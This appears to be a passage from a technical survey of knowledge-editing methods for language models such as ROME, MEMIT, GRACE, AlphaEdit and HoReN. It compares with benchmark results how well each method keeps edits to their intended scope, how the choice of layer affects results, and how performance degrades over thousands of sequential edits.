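| Editor | Paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
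| None | 24.1% | 78.6% | 100% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS without other subjects' keys | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
| RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |

RETS nearly doubles ROME's score on the edited subject's other relations, but it misses many more paraphrases, presumably because the hidden state at the end of the relation depends more on the wording. It also misfires somewhat more often on other subjects and makes the text more repetitive. The fluency score, which falls as word sequences repeat, was 577 for RETS and 623 for ROME. RETS's average over edit success and the three columns above was about one point higher than ROME's on GPT-2 XL and one point lower on GPT-J.

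FiNE, the method in *Precise Localization of Memories*, also relies on the last token of the prompt. It scores each MLP unit by how much its activation there contributes to the old answer, then changes only the output vectors of the highest-scoring units. The researchers tested it on a set of false edits in which only 0.9% of the locality questions named a different subject from the edit. On GPT-J, FiNE left 84.2% of answers unchanged on the first of two locality tests, compared with 53.2% for MEMIT and 37.4% for ROME. On the second, the figures were 54.2%, 40.7% and 33.1%. FiNE also did better than ROME when a question used an alias of the subject, scoring 90.6% against 74.1%, but its text was more repetitive too.

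### Missed edits when the subject's name is absent

A prompt that doesn't name the subject may contain no key close to $k_*$, in which case the edit has little effect. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so a developer has to edit both. MEMIT has the same limitation.

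Informal tests on GPT-2 with hand-picked prompts showed this pattern repeatedly. After a ROME edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model described a route to the tower that passed the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", sometimes adding that the tower was in Rome. After an edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still answered "French" when the prompt described her as the lead actress of one of her films. An edit to where cheese comes from did not change the model's answers about "fromage", the French word for cheese.

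These are all missed edits, and they have the same cause as the misfire about Messi. The subject's name triggers the edit, so the edit affects questions that contain the name but ask about unrelated relations, and it misses relevant questions that don't contain the name. The tests used few examples and a small, old model. A newer model that reasons before answering might first identify the actress by name, which would activate the edited key.

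### Missed edits on unfamiliar question forms

An edit can also fail when the prompt does name the subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied several edits to the same subject, such as a new chief executive and a new headquarters for one company. ROME-style keys are nearly identical for such edits, yet each needs a different value. An existing method, MEMIT-Merge, solves this conflict by finding one value that produces all the new answers.

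The edits used plain statements from S2RKE, a benchmark of multiple edits per subject, and the test asked about the same facts in 2,000 questions preceded by instructions. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge's success rate was 99.2% on the original statements and 75.5% on the questions. The failures on the questions are also missed edits. In one case, edits placed Nigeria's Imo State in Merthyr Tydfil, in Wales, but when asked where it was, the edited model answered Poland, which is neither the old answer nor the new one.

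Liu and colleagues explain them with two quantities. The deviation $D$ is how far a new wording moves the edit's contribution to the output. If $\delta$ is the difference between the key of the question and that of the statement, and $\Delta$ is the weight change, then $D = \lVert \Delta\,\delta \rVert$. The tolerance $R$ is the length of the largest random disturbance to the new value that still leaves the model giving the new answer reliably. Their hypothesis is that an edit carries over only if $D \leq R$. These are the averages from 200 samples:

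| Model | $R$, one edit | $R$, several edits to one subject | $D$ with covariance | $D$ with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.9 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The tolerance falls sharply with several edits because one value has to work for all of them, and the changes they require point in almost unrelated directions. With a single edit, the tolerance is so wide that rewording hardly matters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up, which also causes misfires on other relations.

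They attribute the large deviation to the covariance. In the numerical example, the paraphrase differs from the edited key by −0.2 in the second direction, so it loses 10% of the edit with the covariance and 4% with the identity. The loss is larger with the covariance because $C^{-1}$ magnifies directions that ordinary text rarely uses. But if the paraphrase differed by −0.4 in the first direction, it would lose 10% with the covariance and 16% with the identity. The covariance therefore harms generalization only if rewording mostly changes the key in rarely used directions, and the measured values of $D$ suggest that it does.

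The paper's mathematical argument is weaker than its measurements. Its derivation assumes that $K^\top C^{-1}\delta$ is close to zero, where $K$ holds the edited keys, but that would make $D$ itself close to zero. The comparison with $R$ is also only approximate, because random noise can point in any direction, while rewording a single edit strengthens or weakens the output along one fixed direction. On Llama, $D$ is still greater than $R$ when the identity replaces the covariance, so removing the covariance can't be the whole solution.

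Their method, RoSE, replaces $C$ with the identity and finds the new value using eight differently worded templates for each fact. On the questions with instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored:

| Editor | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 44.7% | 63.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 49.6% | 63.5% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
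| RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |

Both changes contributed to the gain, and part of it comes from optimizing the edit on more varied wordings. More surprisingly, locality barely fell without the covariance. When the identity replaces the covariance, an input whose key is as long as the edited key gets a share of the edit equal to the cosine similarity between the two keys. On Qwen, this similarity averaged only 0.04 between different subjects, so the covariance had little to correct.

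But the locality questions concerned unrelated facts. The similarity can be much higher for subjects that resemble each other, such as "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16", where it is about 0.5. When Liu and colleagues edited the model to state that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also attributed the iPhone 11 to him or his company. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which keeps the covariance.

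## How the choice of layer affects reliability and disturbance

ROME changes one layer's MLP, MEMIT changes several, and GRACE attaches its codebook to a single layer, so the developer has to choose where to edit. Meng and colleagues chose by first looking for where the model recalls facts. The argument is that if a particular layer stores a fact, an edit there can replace it directly, whereas an edit elsewhere would have to compete with the stored version.

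### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues searched for that place with causal tracing, which estimates how much information about an answer each internal vector carries. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves its internal vectors. Hase and colleagues, in their 2023 study of localization, measured a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" at this step.
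2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens and runs the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run, but restores the saved vector at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, that vector carried information about the answer.

The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

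$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For example, if restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.40, the effect would be 0.399/0.922, or about 0.43. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers together because restoring a single layer has only a small effect.

Averaged over many facts, the effects are largest in early layers, which is why ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9. (These numbers count from 1. The range of 3 to 8 given earlier for MEMIT counts from 0.)

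### Testing the argument on 652 facts

Average tracing effects can hide large differences between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly, and for many of them the effect peaked outside the range of layers that MEMIT edits, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If locating a fact first helps in editing it, ROME should work better when it edits a layer where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

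In one study, researchers edited each fact separately at layers spread from the first to the last. They measured the rewrite score, the fraction of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers.

They also used regression to measure how much of the variation in scores each factor could explain:

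| Score | Edit layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite (the edit prompt) | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighborhood (similar subjects) | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Once the regression includes the edit layer, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points to the explained variation in rewrite scores.

The figure of 94.7% comes almost entirely from the last layer, layer 28. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other tested layer. The regression's reported error implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is almost exactly what seven layers averaging 0.98 and one averaging 0.05 would produce. Hase and colleagues report no regression without layer 28, but the choice among the other layers can have made very little difference to reliability.

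This also weakens the test of causal tracing, because when nearly every edit succeeds, the tracing effect has little variation to explain. The paraphrase scores are better evidence because they vary more, and for them the tracing effect adds 2.4 points. Even that small amount may not help in choosing a layer, because the average of the three scores tended to fall slightly as the tracing effect rose.

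Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the experiment with fine-tuning and MEMIT, on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and with a different localization method that sets vectors to zero. They also examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where localization should help most, but the tracing effect added only 0.2 points.

They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. For erasing a fact, where knowing its location in the model might plausibly help, the tracing effect added at most 0.3 points to the explained variation in rewrite scores across the four editors. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from training the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name. This task uses the same kind of input as tracing but has little practical use.

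### Disturbance at different layers

The layer explains only 1.1% of the variation in ROME's neighborhood scores. It may still affect locality, because the percentage is a share of all the variation between individual edits, and some facts have neighbors that are much easier to disturb. The neighborhood score also records only changes in the new answer's probability. But the average scores stayed between 0.9 and 1 at every layer, so changing the layer did little to prevent edits from spreading to similar subjects.

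The effect of layer choice was clearer for other facts about the edited subject. CounterFact has no suitable prompts for these, so Hase and colleagues had the original model continue "[subject] is a" several times, then measured how much less probability the edited model assigned to those texts. Editing later layers generally caused less disturbance by this measure, roughly the reverse of the pattern for the other scores. Including this measure in the overall average reduced the differences between layers and shifted the best results slightly toward the middle of the model.

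### Why an edit works where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Each transformer block adds to the hidden state, so a strong enough addition at layer 13 could outweigh information about the old answer that entered at layer 5 or enters later at layer 17. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not test this hypothesis, and they note that it would be surprising, because swapping the layers of a transformer usually does great damage.

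On this view, causal tracing shows which vectors carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, but a developer needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. Tracing was still useful for finding the right token, the last one in the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

The last layer is an exception because no attention block follows its MLP. ROME's new value appears at the subject's last token, and attention in a later layer has to carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. An edit to the last MLP can therefore affect the answer only through the part of the change that also applies to the final token's key, which is usually small.

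The study is also limited to short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues tuned each editor's settings at only one layer (layer 6 for GPT-J), so other layers might do better with their own settings.

### One fixed layer for every fact

If tracing each fact does not help, a developer could use the same layer for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this approach in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma 3 12B. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that had the highest average reliability, which they call the golden layer.

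In most cases, the fixed layer was nearly as reliable as the best layer for each fact. On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, its reliability was 99.9%, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. The difference was not statistically significant in six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of longer biographical statements, where the fixed layer scored 82.6% against 89.0% on GPT-2 XL and 85.4% against 93.0% on Gemma 3. The comparison favors the per-fact choice, because its score counts an edit as successful if any one of up to 48 attempts worked.

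Reliability is often nearly the same over a wide range of layers, even though the term "golden layer" suggests a single special one. On CounterFact with Gemma 3, layers 8 and 35 (numbered from 0 by Datta and colleagues) scored 99.4% and 100%. On zsRE with Llama-2-7B, three randomly chosen layers averaged 95.8%, half a point below the layer selected by the paper's own method. The choice mattered more for paraphrases, with 81.2% for the random layers and 89.9% for the selected one.

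A developer can find a good fixed layer by trying every layer on a small sample. Datta and colleagues used about 10% of each dataset for this and tested on the rest. Samples from a different dataset usually worked too, with an average loss of about 1.8 points, but the loss was sometimes much larger. For Gemma 3 on WikiBio, edits to the layer chosen with CounterFact had a reliability of 68.1%, compared with 85.2% for the layer chosen with a WikiBio sample. The best layers also differed between models, so a developer has to repeat the search for each model.

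### Choosing a layer from gradients

Trying every layer takes a long time, so Datta and colleagues propose a score that requires no edits. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would alter the model's loss on some text. For each sample question, they compute two gradients for every layer $L$: $g_L$ for the question with the old answer, and $g'_L$ for the question with the new one. The layer's score is the sum of the dot products over all sample questions:

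$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i} \cdot g'_{L,i}$$

The method selects the layer with the highest score, after excluding extreme outliers. For example, if the gradients for one question are (3, 1) and (2, 2) at layer A, and (4, 0) and (0, 4) at layer B, then layer A scores 8 and layer B scores 0, although both gradients are longer at B. A high score thus requires gradients that are large and point in similar directions.

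Finding a layer this way was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. The gains over causal tracing were modest: across three editors on GPT-2 XL, the overall score improved by an average of 1.9%. The largest reliability gain in that comparison was with R-ROME on WikiBio, from 68.9% to 74.8%.

The mathematical argument for the score is less convincing than the results. To reduce the loss on the new answer by a small amount $\delta$, the shortest weight change has length $\delta / \lVert g'_L \rVert$. Datta and colleagues show that for a single question this length is at most $\delta G / \phi_L$, where $G$ is the largest old-answer gradient in any layer. A high score therefore guarantees that a small change is enough, and they argue that a small change better preserves other knowledge.

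But the exact length of the weight change depends only on the new answer's gradient, so the argument would favor choosing the layer by that gradient alone. In a test on WikiBio, doing so selected a much worse layer on GPT-2 XL, with a reliability of only 40.6%, while the two methods had identical results on the other two models. The evidence in this test that the old answer's gradient helps comes from one model, and the derivation does not explain why it helps. A shorter weight change also need not cause less disturbance, because disturbance depends on which keys the change affects.

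### When a more reliable layer costs locality

The layer with the highest reliability often has lower locality than another layer. Datta and colleagues report which layer did best on each measure when they edited with R-ROME:

| Model and dataset | Reliability | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 19 | 17 | 47 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| Llama-2-7B, zsRE | 10 | 6 | 3 |
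| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 4 | 15 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, zsRE | 18 | 40 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CounterFact | 35 | 40 | 0 |

Layer 47, the last of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, had the best locality on all five datasets, always above 99.5%, presumably because an edit there has little effect on any output, including the answer it should change. A developer who chose the layer by locality alone would therefore get edits that barely change the intended answer. On Llama and Gemma, the best layers for locality were scattered, so later layers are not safer as a general rule.

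Changing from the layer selected by causal tracing to the one selected by the gradient score shows how much locality can change:

| Editor, model and dataset | Layer chosen by | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET, GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | Tracing | 82.6% | 38.9% |
| | Gradients | 84.3% | 27.9% |
| R-ROME, Gemma 3, zsRE | Tracing | 85.8% | 94.2% |
| | Gradients | 95.4% | 77.4% |
| R-ROME, Gemma 3, WikiBio | Tracing | 68.2% | 65.5% |
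| | Gradients | 81.2% | 80.0% |

EMMET combines the approaches of ROME and MEMIT. On WikiBio, the new layer raised reliability by less than 2 points and lowered locality by 11. With Gemma 3 on zsRE, reliability rose more, and accuracy on paraphrases rose from 70.4% to 88.0%. But locality fell by almost 17 points, even though zsRE's locality questions are unrelated to the edits.

In the last pair of rows, the layer selected by gradients was better for Gemma 3 on both measures on WikiBio, so the two do not have to conflict. Some layers are poor choices, and moving away from them improves both. A developer therefore needs to measure locality at each candidate layer, using negatives that resemble the edits, instead of inferring it from reliability.

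### Fine-tuning at different locations

Fine-tuning depends even less on location than ROME does. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B separately on 1,000 zsRE edits. Within each layer, they tried the whole layer, the attention block, the MLP, and each of two MLP matrices alone. Almost every location could produce the new answers. The locations differed more in how well the model kept its general abilities, and MLPs in the middle to late layers did best on all three models. Their method, LocFT-BF, therefore edits those MLPs.

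That choice protects general abilities, but not necessarily the facts closest to an edit. LocFT-BF still had very low locality on CounterFact, as reported earlier.

Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary language model knows, so it is hard to measure all the damage an edit does. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small model on invented data. The model had 31 million parameters in six blocks and learned six facts about each of 120,000 artificial subjects. Subjects, relations and answers used separate sets of tokens. Before editing, the model reached 95% accuracy.

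They then fine-tuned every combination of the six blocks, changing only the MLPs, only the attention, or both. For one edit or ten, changing the MLP or the attention in a single block was enough to insert the new answers while preserving the rest. For a single edit, changing fewer blocks generally preserved more of the other facts. With ten edits, the choice of block mattered more, and changing the first or last MLP, or the last attention block, preserved the most facts.

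The location can also determine whether an edit carries over to its consequences, even among locations where the edit is equally reliable. In another version of the data, the answer for one relation completely determined the answer for a second. Fine-tuning any of several blocks could edit the first relation, but depending on the block, the second sometimes kept its old answer. This happened particularly when fine-tuning included the attention in the first block or the MLP in the last block.

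Iofinova and Alistarh also tried to predict the best block with a form of causal tracing that replaces vectors with those from another fact instead of adding noise. Tracing identified the first MLP, which was the best place for ROME, but mostly missed the last blocks, where fine-tuning preserved the most other facts. This result is consistent with Hase and colleagues' conclusion that tracing is a poor general guide, but it suggests that average results can still identify a good layer for ROME. The invented data has a very simple structure, and a six-block model cannot show which layers are best in a model with 32 or 48 blocks.

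### Gates need a layer that groups inputs by meaning

For a gate that compares hidden states, the choice of layer determines which inputs have similar hidden states. In a good layer, rewordings of the edit prompt lie close to its key, and other questions lie farther away.

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this by attaching GRACE to blocks 0, 2, 4 and 6 of a small T5 model. They made 3,000 edits using some of the ten wordings of each of 1,000 zsRE questions, and held out the other wordings for testing. The interior blocks, 2 and 4, did best overall. With both a small and a large initial radius, they retained the edits, preserved performance on the original task and generalized well to unseen wordings. Blocks 0 and 6 needed more keys and generalized worse, and block 6 did not generalize at all with a small radius.

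The number of keys helps explain the difference. GRACE can expand an existing key only when a new wording falls near it, so a layer that needs many keys scatters rewordings of the same question. Hartvigsen and colleagues conclude that GRACE works best in layers that place equivalent inputs close together. But zsRE's unrelated questions are easy to tell apart from its paraphrases, so the test does not show which block would best exclude hard negatives.

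In their test of lexical bias, Rizwan and colleagues measured how often the irrelevant prompt was nearer to the edited prompt than the paraphrase was at each layer. In most models, this share was high in the first layer, fell in the next few, rose again in the middle and declined slightly toward the end. They suggest that early layers keep information about each token mostly separate, and that repeated attention then mixes it across the prompt.

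PENME was placed at the second layer of every model because the bias was low there. Its learned projection can also work at other layers, but it needs less training where the original vectors already separate the prompts fairly well. An early layer also saves computation, because when an input matches an edit, the system can stop processing it there and use the stored answer.

The best layer probably depends on the model and on how the gate compares inputs, so the curve does not identify it for every gate. PENME averages the vectors of all tokens in the Llama and GPT models, whereas GRACE compares only the last token when a model generates text. In an early layer, the vector for a final word such as "is" may contain little information about the subject. The 2026 follow-up on lexical bias found fewer errors at later layers in newer models.

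### Why a gate and a weight edit may need different layers

A gate needs a layer where distances between representations reflect meaning, but it does not depend on later layers. A weight edit needs enough later layers to carry the new value to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. PENME can work at the second layer because it returns stored text and does not have to influence the rest of the model's computation.

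GRACE has to satisfy both requirements at a single layer, because it compares the input and inserts the replacement vector there. On GPT-2 XL, Hartvigsen and colleagues used the 36th of 48 layers, since edits in later layers succeeded less consistently. WISE has the same constraint because it computes its routing score from the edited matrix, so the layer that holds the edits also has to distinguish edited inputs from unrelated ones. MELO separates the two tasks, comparing hidden states at one layer and adding weights to several later ones.

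The difference also affects comparisons between editors. Hartvigsen and colleagues made every method edit the same layer, so on GPT-2 XL they ran ROME at the 36th layer too. After all 1,392 corrections, perplexity on the corrected sentences was 103.8 with ROME and 7.1 with GRACE. Hase and colleagues used layer 18 as ROME's default for this model, and the best layers for R-ROME were around layer 18 too. ROME might have struggled with so many consecutive edits at any layer, but using a layer chosen to suit GRACE probably made ROME's result worse.

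## How scope control degrades as edits accumulate

Sequential editing means making many edits to the same model over time, as an operator does to keep it up to date. A scope boundary that holds after one edit can fail after thousands. Each new weight edit changes a matrix that earlier edits rely on, and each new entry in a gated memory adds a key that an input can match by mistake.

### How small changes add up

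A weight edit changes the output for an unrelated key $k$ by some share $s(k)$ of the change it makes for its own key. If $\delta_i$ is the intended change of edit $i$, the total after $N$ edits to one matrix is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(k)\,\delta_i$$

Suppose each $\delta_i$ has length 1 and each share is 0.02, so a single edit has almost no effect on the unrelated input. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of $N$, reaching length 1, the size of a full edit, after 2,500 edits. If they all point the same way, the total reaches that length after 50 edits.

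The same sum applies to the keys of earlier edits, so later edits can overwrite earlier ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 zsRE edits, finishing each one before starting the next. At the end, the success rate was 96% for the last 200 edits and 51% for the first 200. When they trained on all 1,000 edits together in several passes, every group of 200 reached at least 97%. LocFT-BF trains this way, so it needs all the edits at once or must retrain on the accumulated set when a new edit arrives.

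Protections computed at the start can also become outdated. AlphaEdit computes its projection once, from a fixed sample of text, and then edits five consecutive layers. For inputs that the sample doesn't cover, edits to the lower layers change the keys that reach the upper ones, and the projection doesn't reflect those new keys.

### Six editors on the same edits

The widest comparison by number of edits comes from Fang and colleagues, who tested HoReN against five other editors on zsRE. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with reliability, generalization and locality in that order:

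| Editor | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.03 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.98 / 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.18 / 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.91 / 0.89 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.42 |
| WISE | 0.83 / 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.36 / 0.98 |
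| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.06 / 1.00 |
| HoReN | 0.99 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.96 |

AlphaEdit declined slowly at first, with a locality of 0.65 after 2,000 edits, and had collapsed on all three measures by 5,000. Fang and colleagues blame the fixed projection, which cannot include directions that later edits add. This explains the slow decline better than the sudden collapse. The collapse may come from feedback between layers, in which distorted outputs produce distorted keys and each further edit starts from a worse model.

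The point of collapse depends on the model. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's locality was 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.88 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95 on a 32-billion-parameter model. Fang and colleagues did not run AlphaEdit or UltraEdit beyond 1,000 edits on the other models because it would have taken too long.

The HoReN test on Llama 3.1 8B continued to 50,000 edits. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generalization above 0.91, while locality fell gradually to 0.89. However, HoReN's own developers ran the test, and they used only zsRE. Its negatives are easy, so the results do not show how HoReN would handle hard ones at that scale. On WikiBigEdit, which has harder negatives, HoReN's locality was already down to 0.68 after 500 edits and 0.63 after 3,000. AlphaEdit's fell from 0.27 to 0.17 over the same range.

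### Crowded and shared memories

HoReN's slow loss of locality is what one would expect from a growing list of keys. If an unrelated input has a small chance $p$ of matching any one key, and the matches are independent, its chance of matching none of $N$ keys is

$$(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 2.3 in a million, this gives 0.998 for 1,000 keys, 0.98 for 10,000 and 0.89 for 50,000, close to the measured locality of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.89. A misfire rate too small to notice in a test of 100 edits can therefore matter after tens of thousands. Real keys aren't independent, because edits cluster around popular subjects, so questions about those subjects would be more likely to trigger a misfire.

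GRACE barely changes with scale because its gate hardly ever applies an edit to anything except the edit prompt.

WISE has the opposite weakness to AlphaEdit. Its locality stayed high on Llama 3.1, but its reliability fell from 0.83 to 0.37 between 100 and 10,000 edits because the edits interfere with each other in the copied matrix they share. The gate can deteriorate too, because new edits can lower its shared threshold but never raise it. On Qwen2.5-7B, locality fell from 1.00 after 100 edits to 0.60 after 1,000, but rose to 0.81 after 2,000, so the threshold cannot be the only cause.

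### Losing locality without losing general ability

Jeong and colleagues compared editors separately, although not HoReN, and measured both locality and general ability. The ability score averages five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the scores in percent were:

| Editor | CounterFact locality | CounterFact ability | zsRE locality | zsRE ability |
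|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 62.1 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 17.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8 | 25.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| UltraEdit | 6.4 | 60.8 | 35.2 | 60.6 |
| LocFT-BF | 1.9 | 41.9 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| KLOD | 44.8 | 60.8 | 86.5 | 61.4 |

ROME and AlphaEdit damaged the model as a whole. On CounterFact, UltraEdit preserved nearly all of the model's general ability but changed almost every answer about neighboring subjects, a failure that benchmarks of general ability alone would not have revealed.

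Jeong and colleagues also examined what the changed answers became, using a version of their method, KLOD, without its preservation terms. On zsRE, 49% of the tokens changed, but fewer than 0.1% changed to part of the new answer from the edit paired with each question. On CounterFact, 98% changed, and 19% changed to part of the paired edit's new answer. Most of the damage therefore doesn't seem to come from a single edit being applied too broadly. But the count covers only the paired edit, so it would miss answers that spread from any of the other 2,999 edits.

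Yang and colleagues also made 3,000 zsRE edits and let the models generate freely. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B's ability score stayed at 54.7, close to the original 57.3, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 58.5 to 16.3 and Mistral 7B's from 44.8 to 15.1. WISE had a reliability of 4% on Llama, which confirms its decline. Both groups agree that AlphaEdit can collapse by 3,000 edits, but they disagree about how much it damages Llama 3 8B.

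### ROME's collapse and its repair

ROME can also break a model suddenly, and accumulated edits do not cause this. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traced sudden failures during sequential editing to edits of particular facts. Those edits also disabled an undamaged model when they were made first. A longer sequence is just more likely to include one of these facts.

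Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause in ROME's published code. The formula divides the update by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, using the subject's averaged key in both places. The code instead computed

$$k_*^\top C^{-1} k_u$$

where $k_u$ is the key from the bare prompt. The intended denominator is always positive, since $C$ is a covariance matrix with an inverse. The mixed version can be close to zero when the two keys differ, and dividing by it makes the update enormous.

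In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the denominator of ROME's update on GPT-2 XL. It averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that broke the model, which makes the update 240 times as large if nothing else changes. In the worst case, perplexity on a set of test texts rose from 69 to over 26,000. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token cannot use information from any other token, and its key is unlike those of later tokens. Llama and Mistral models put a special marker before the text, so the subject never comes first. The code error therefore probably doesn't explain why ROME failed within 100 edits on Llama 3.1.

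The repaired version, R-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. Gupta and colleagues tested it on GPT-J with 5,000 CounterFact edits, made separately and then in sequence:

| Version and test | New answer preferred on edit prompt | On paraphrases | Old answer preferred for neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, separate edits | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| R-ROME, separate edits | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
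| ROME, in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| R-ROME, in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

R-ROME prevents the collapse, but the model still loses most of its locality. A model that chose randomly between the two answers would score 50% in the last column. With R-ROME, the correct answer's average lead in probability fell from 26 percentage points after separate edits to 0.16 after the sequence.

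The repair also leaves some edits ineffective. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made the same correction, only 5% of the formerly harmful edits succeeded on GPT-2 XL, because the test prompt still began with the subject and produced the unusual key. Adding random text before the prompt raised the success rate to 100%, but only 17% of paraphrases gave the new answer.

### Limiting the growth of the weights

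Even without a collapse, repeated edits make the edited layer's weights larger. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, tracked the sum of these weights' absolute values in GPT-2 XL. The sum grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, compared with at most 0.27% in ordinary fine-tuning.

Their method, Editing Anchor Compression, makes each update smaller by using only part of the new value vector. It works in these steps:

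1. It runs half of the usual optimization steps for the value.
2. It multiplies each entry of the vector by that entry's gradient, which shows how strongly the entry affects the loss.
3. It keeps the entries whose product is large in absolute terms, called editing anchors, and sets the rest to zero.
4. It trains the anchors for the remaining steps, with a penalty on large values that is weaker for the most important entries.

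For example, if the value is (3, 0.1, −2) and the gradient is (0.5, 4, 0.1), the products are 1.5, 0.4 and −0.2. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the first two entries of the value and removes the third, even though −2 is much larger in magnitude than 0.1.

Compressing each edit made by ROME or MEMIT preserved over 70% of general ability in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B and retained more of the edits. General ability still declined after many edits, which Xu and colleagues attribute to noise that each compressed edit still adds.

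Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, explain why growth in the matrix does harm. Unusually large outputs from an edited layer dominate the hidden state, which helps the edits succeed but reduces the influence of other layers. Their method, ENCORE, stops optimizing each edit before it overfits and limits the growth of the matrix. It made 10,000 sequential edits without reducing performance on other tasks.

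Controlling the size of the matrix may not be enough to protect neighboring facts. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed that size in Xu and colleagues' test, but LocFT-BF, another fine-tuning method, lost nearly all its locality on CounterFact.

UltraEdit instead controls the scale of updates by normalizing each new edit with running statistics of the hidden states, so that later edits stay on a similar scale to earlier ones. It computes each weight change in a single step from the hidden states at the chosen layers and a gradient that points toward the desired answer. It needs no prior training and stores no past edits. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, an edit took 0.22 seconds, compared with 12.3 for AlphaEdit.

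The HoReN comparison shows that the normalization prevents a sudden collapse over the first 10,000 edits, but it does not prevent the gradual loss of locality. Yang and colleagues found that UltraEdit's general ability also fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) introduces StableEdit, which builds on the same normalization. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, StableEdit beat UltraEdit on every reported measure on three models. Its longest test reached 2 million edits.

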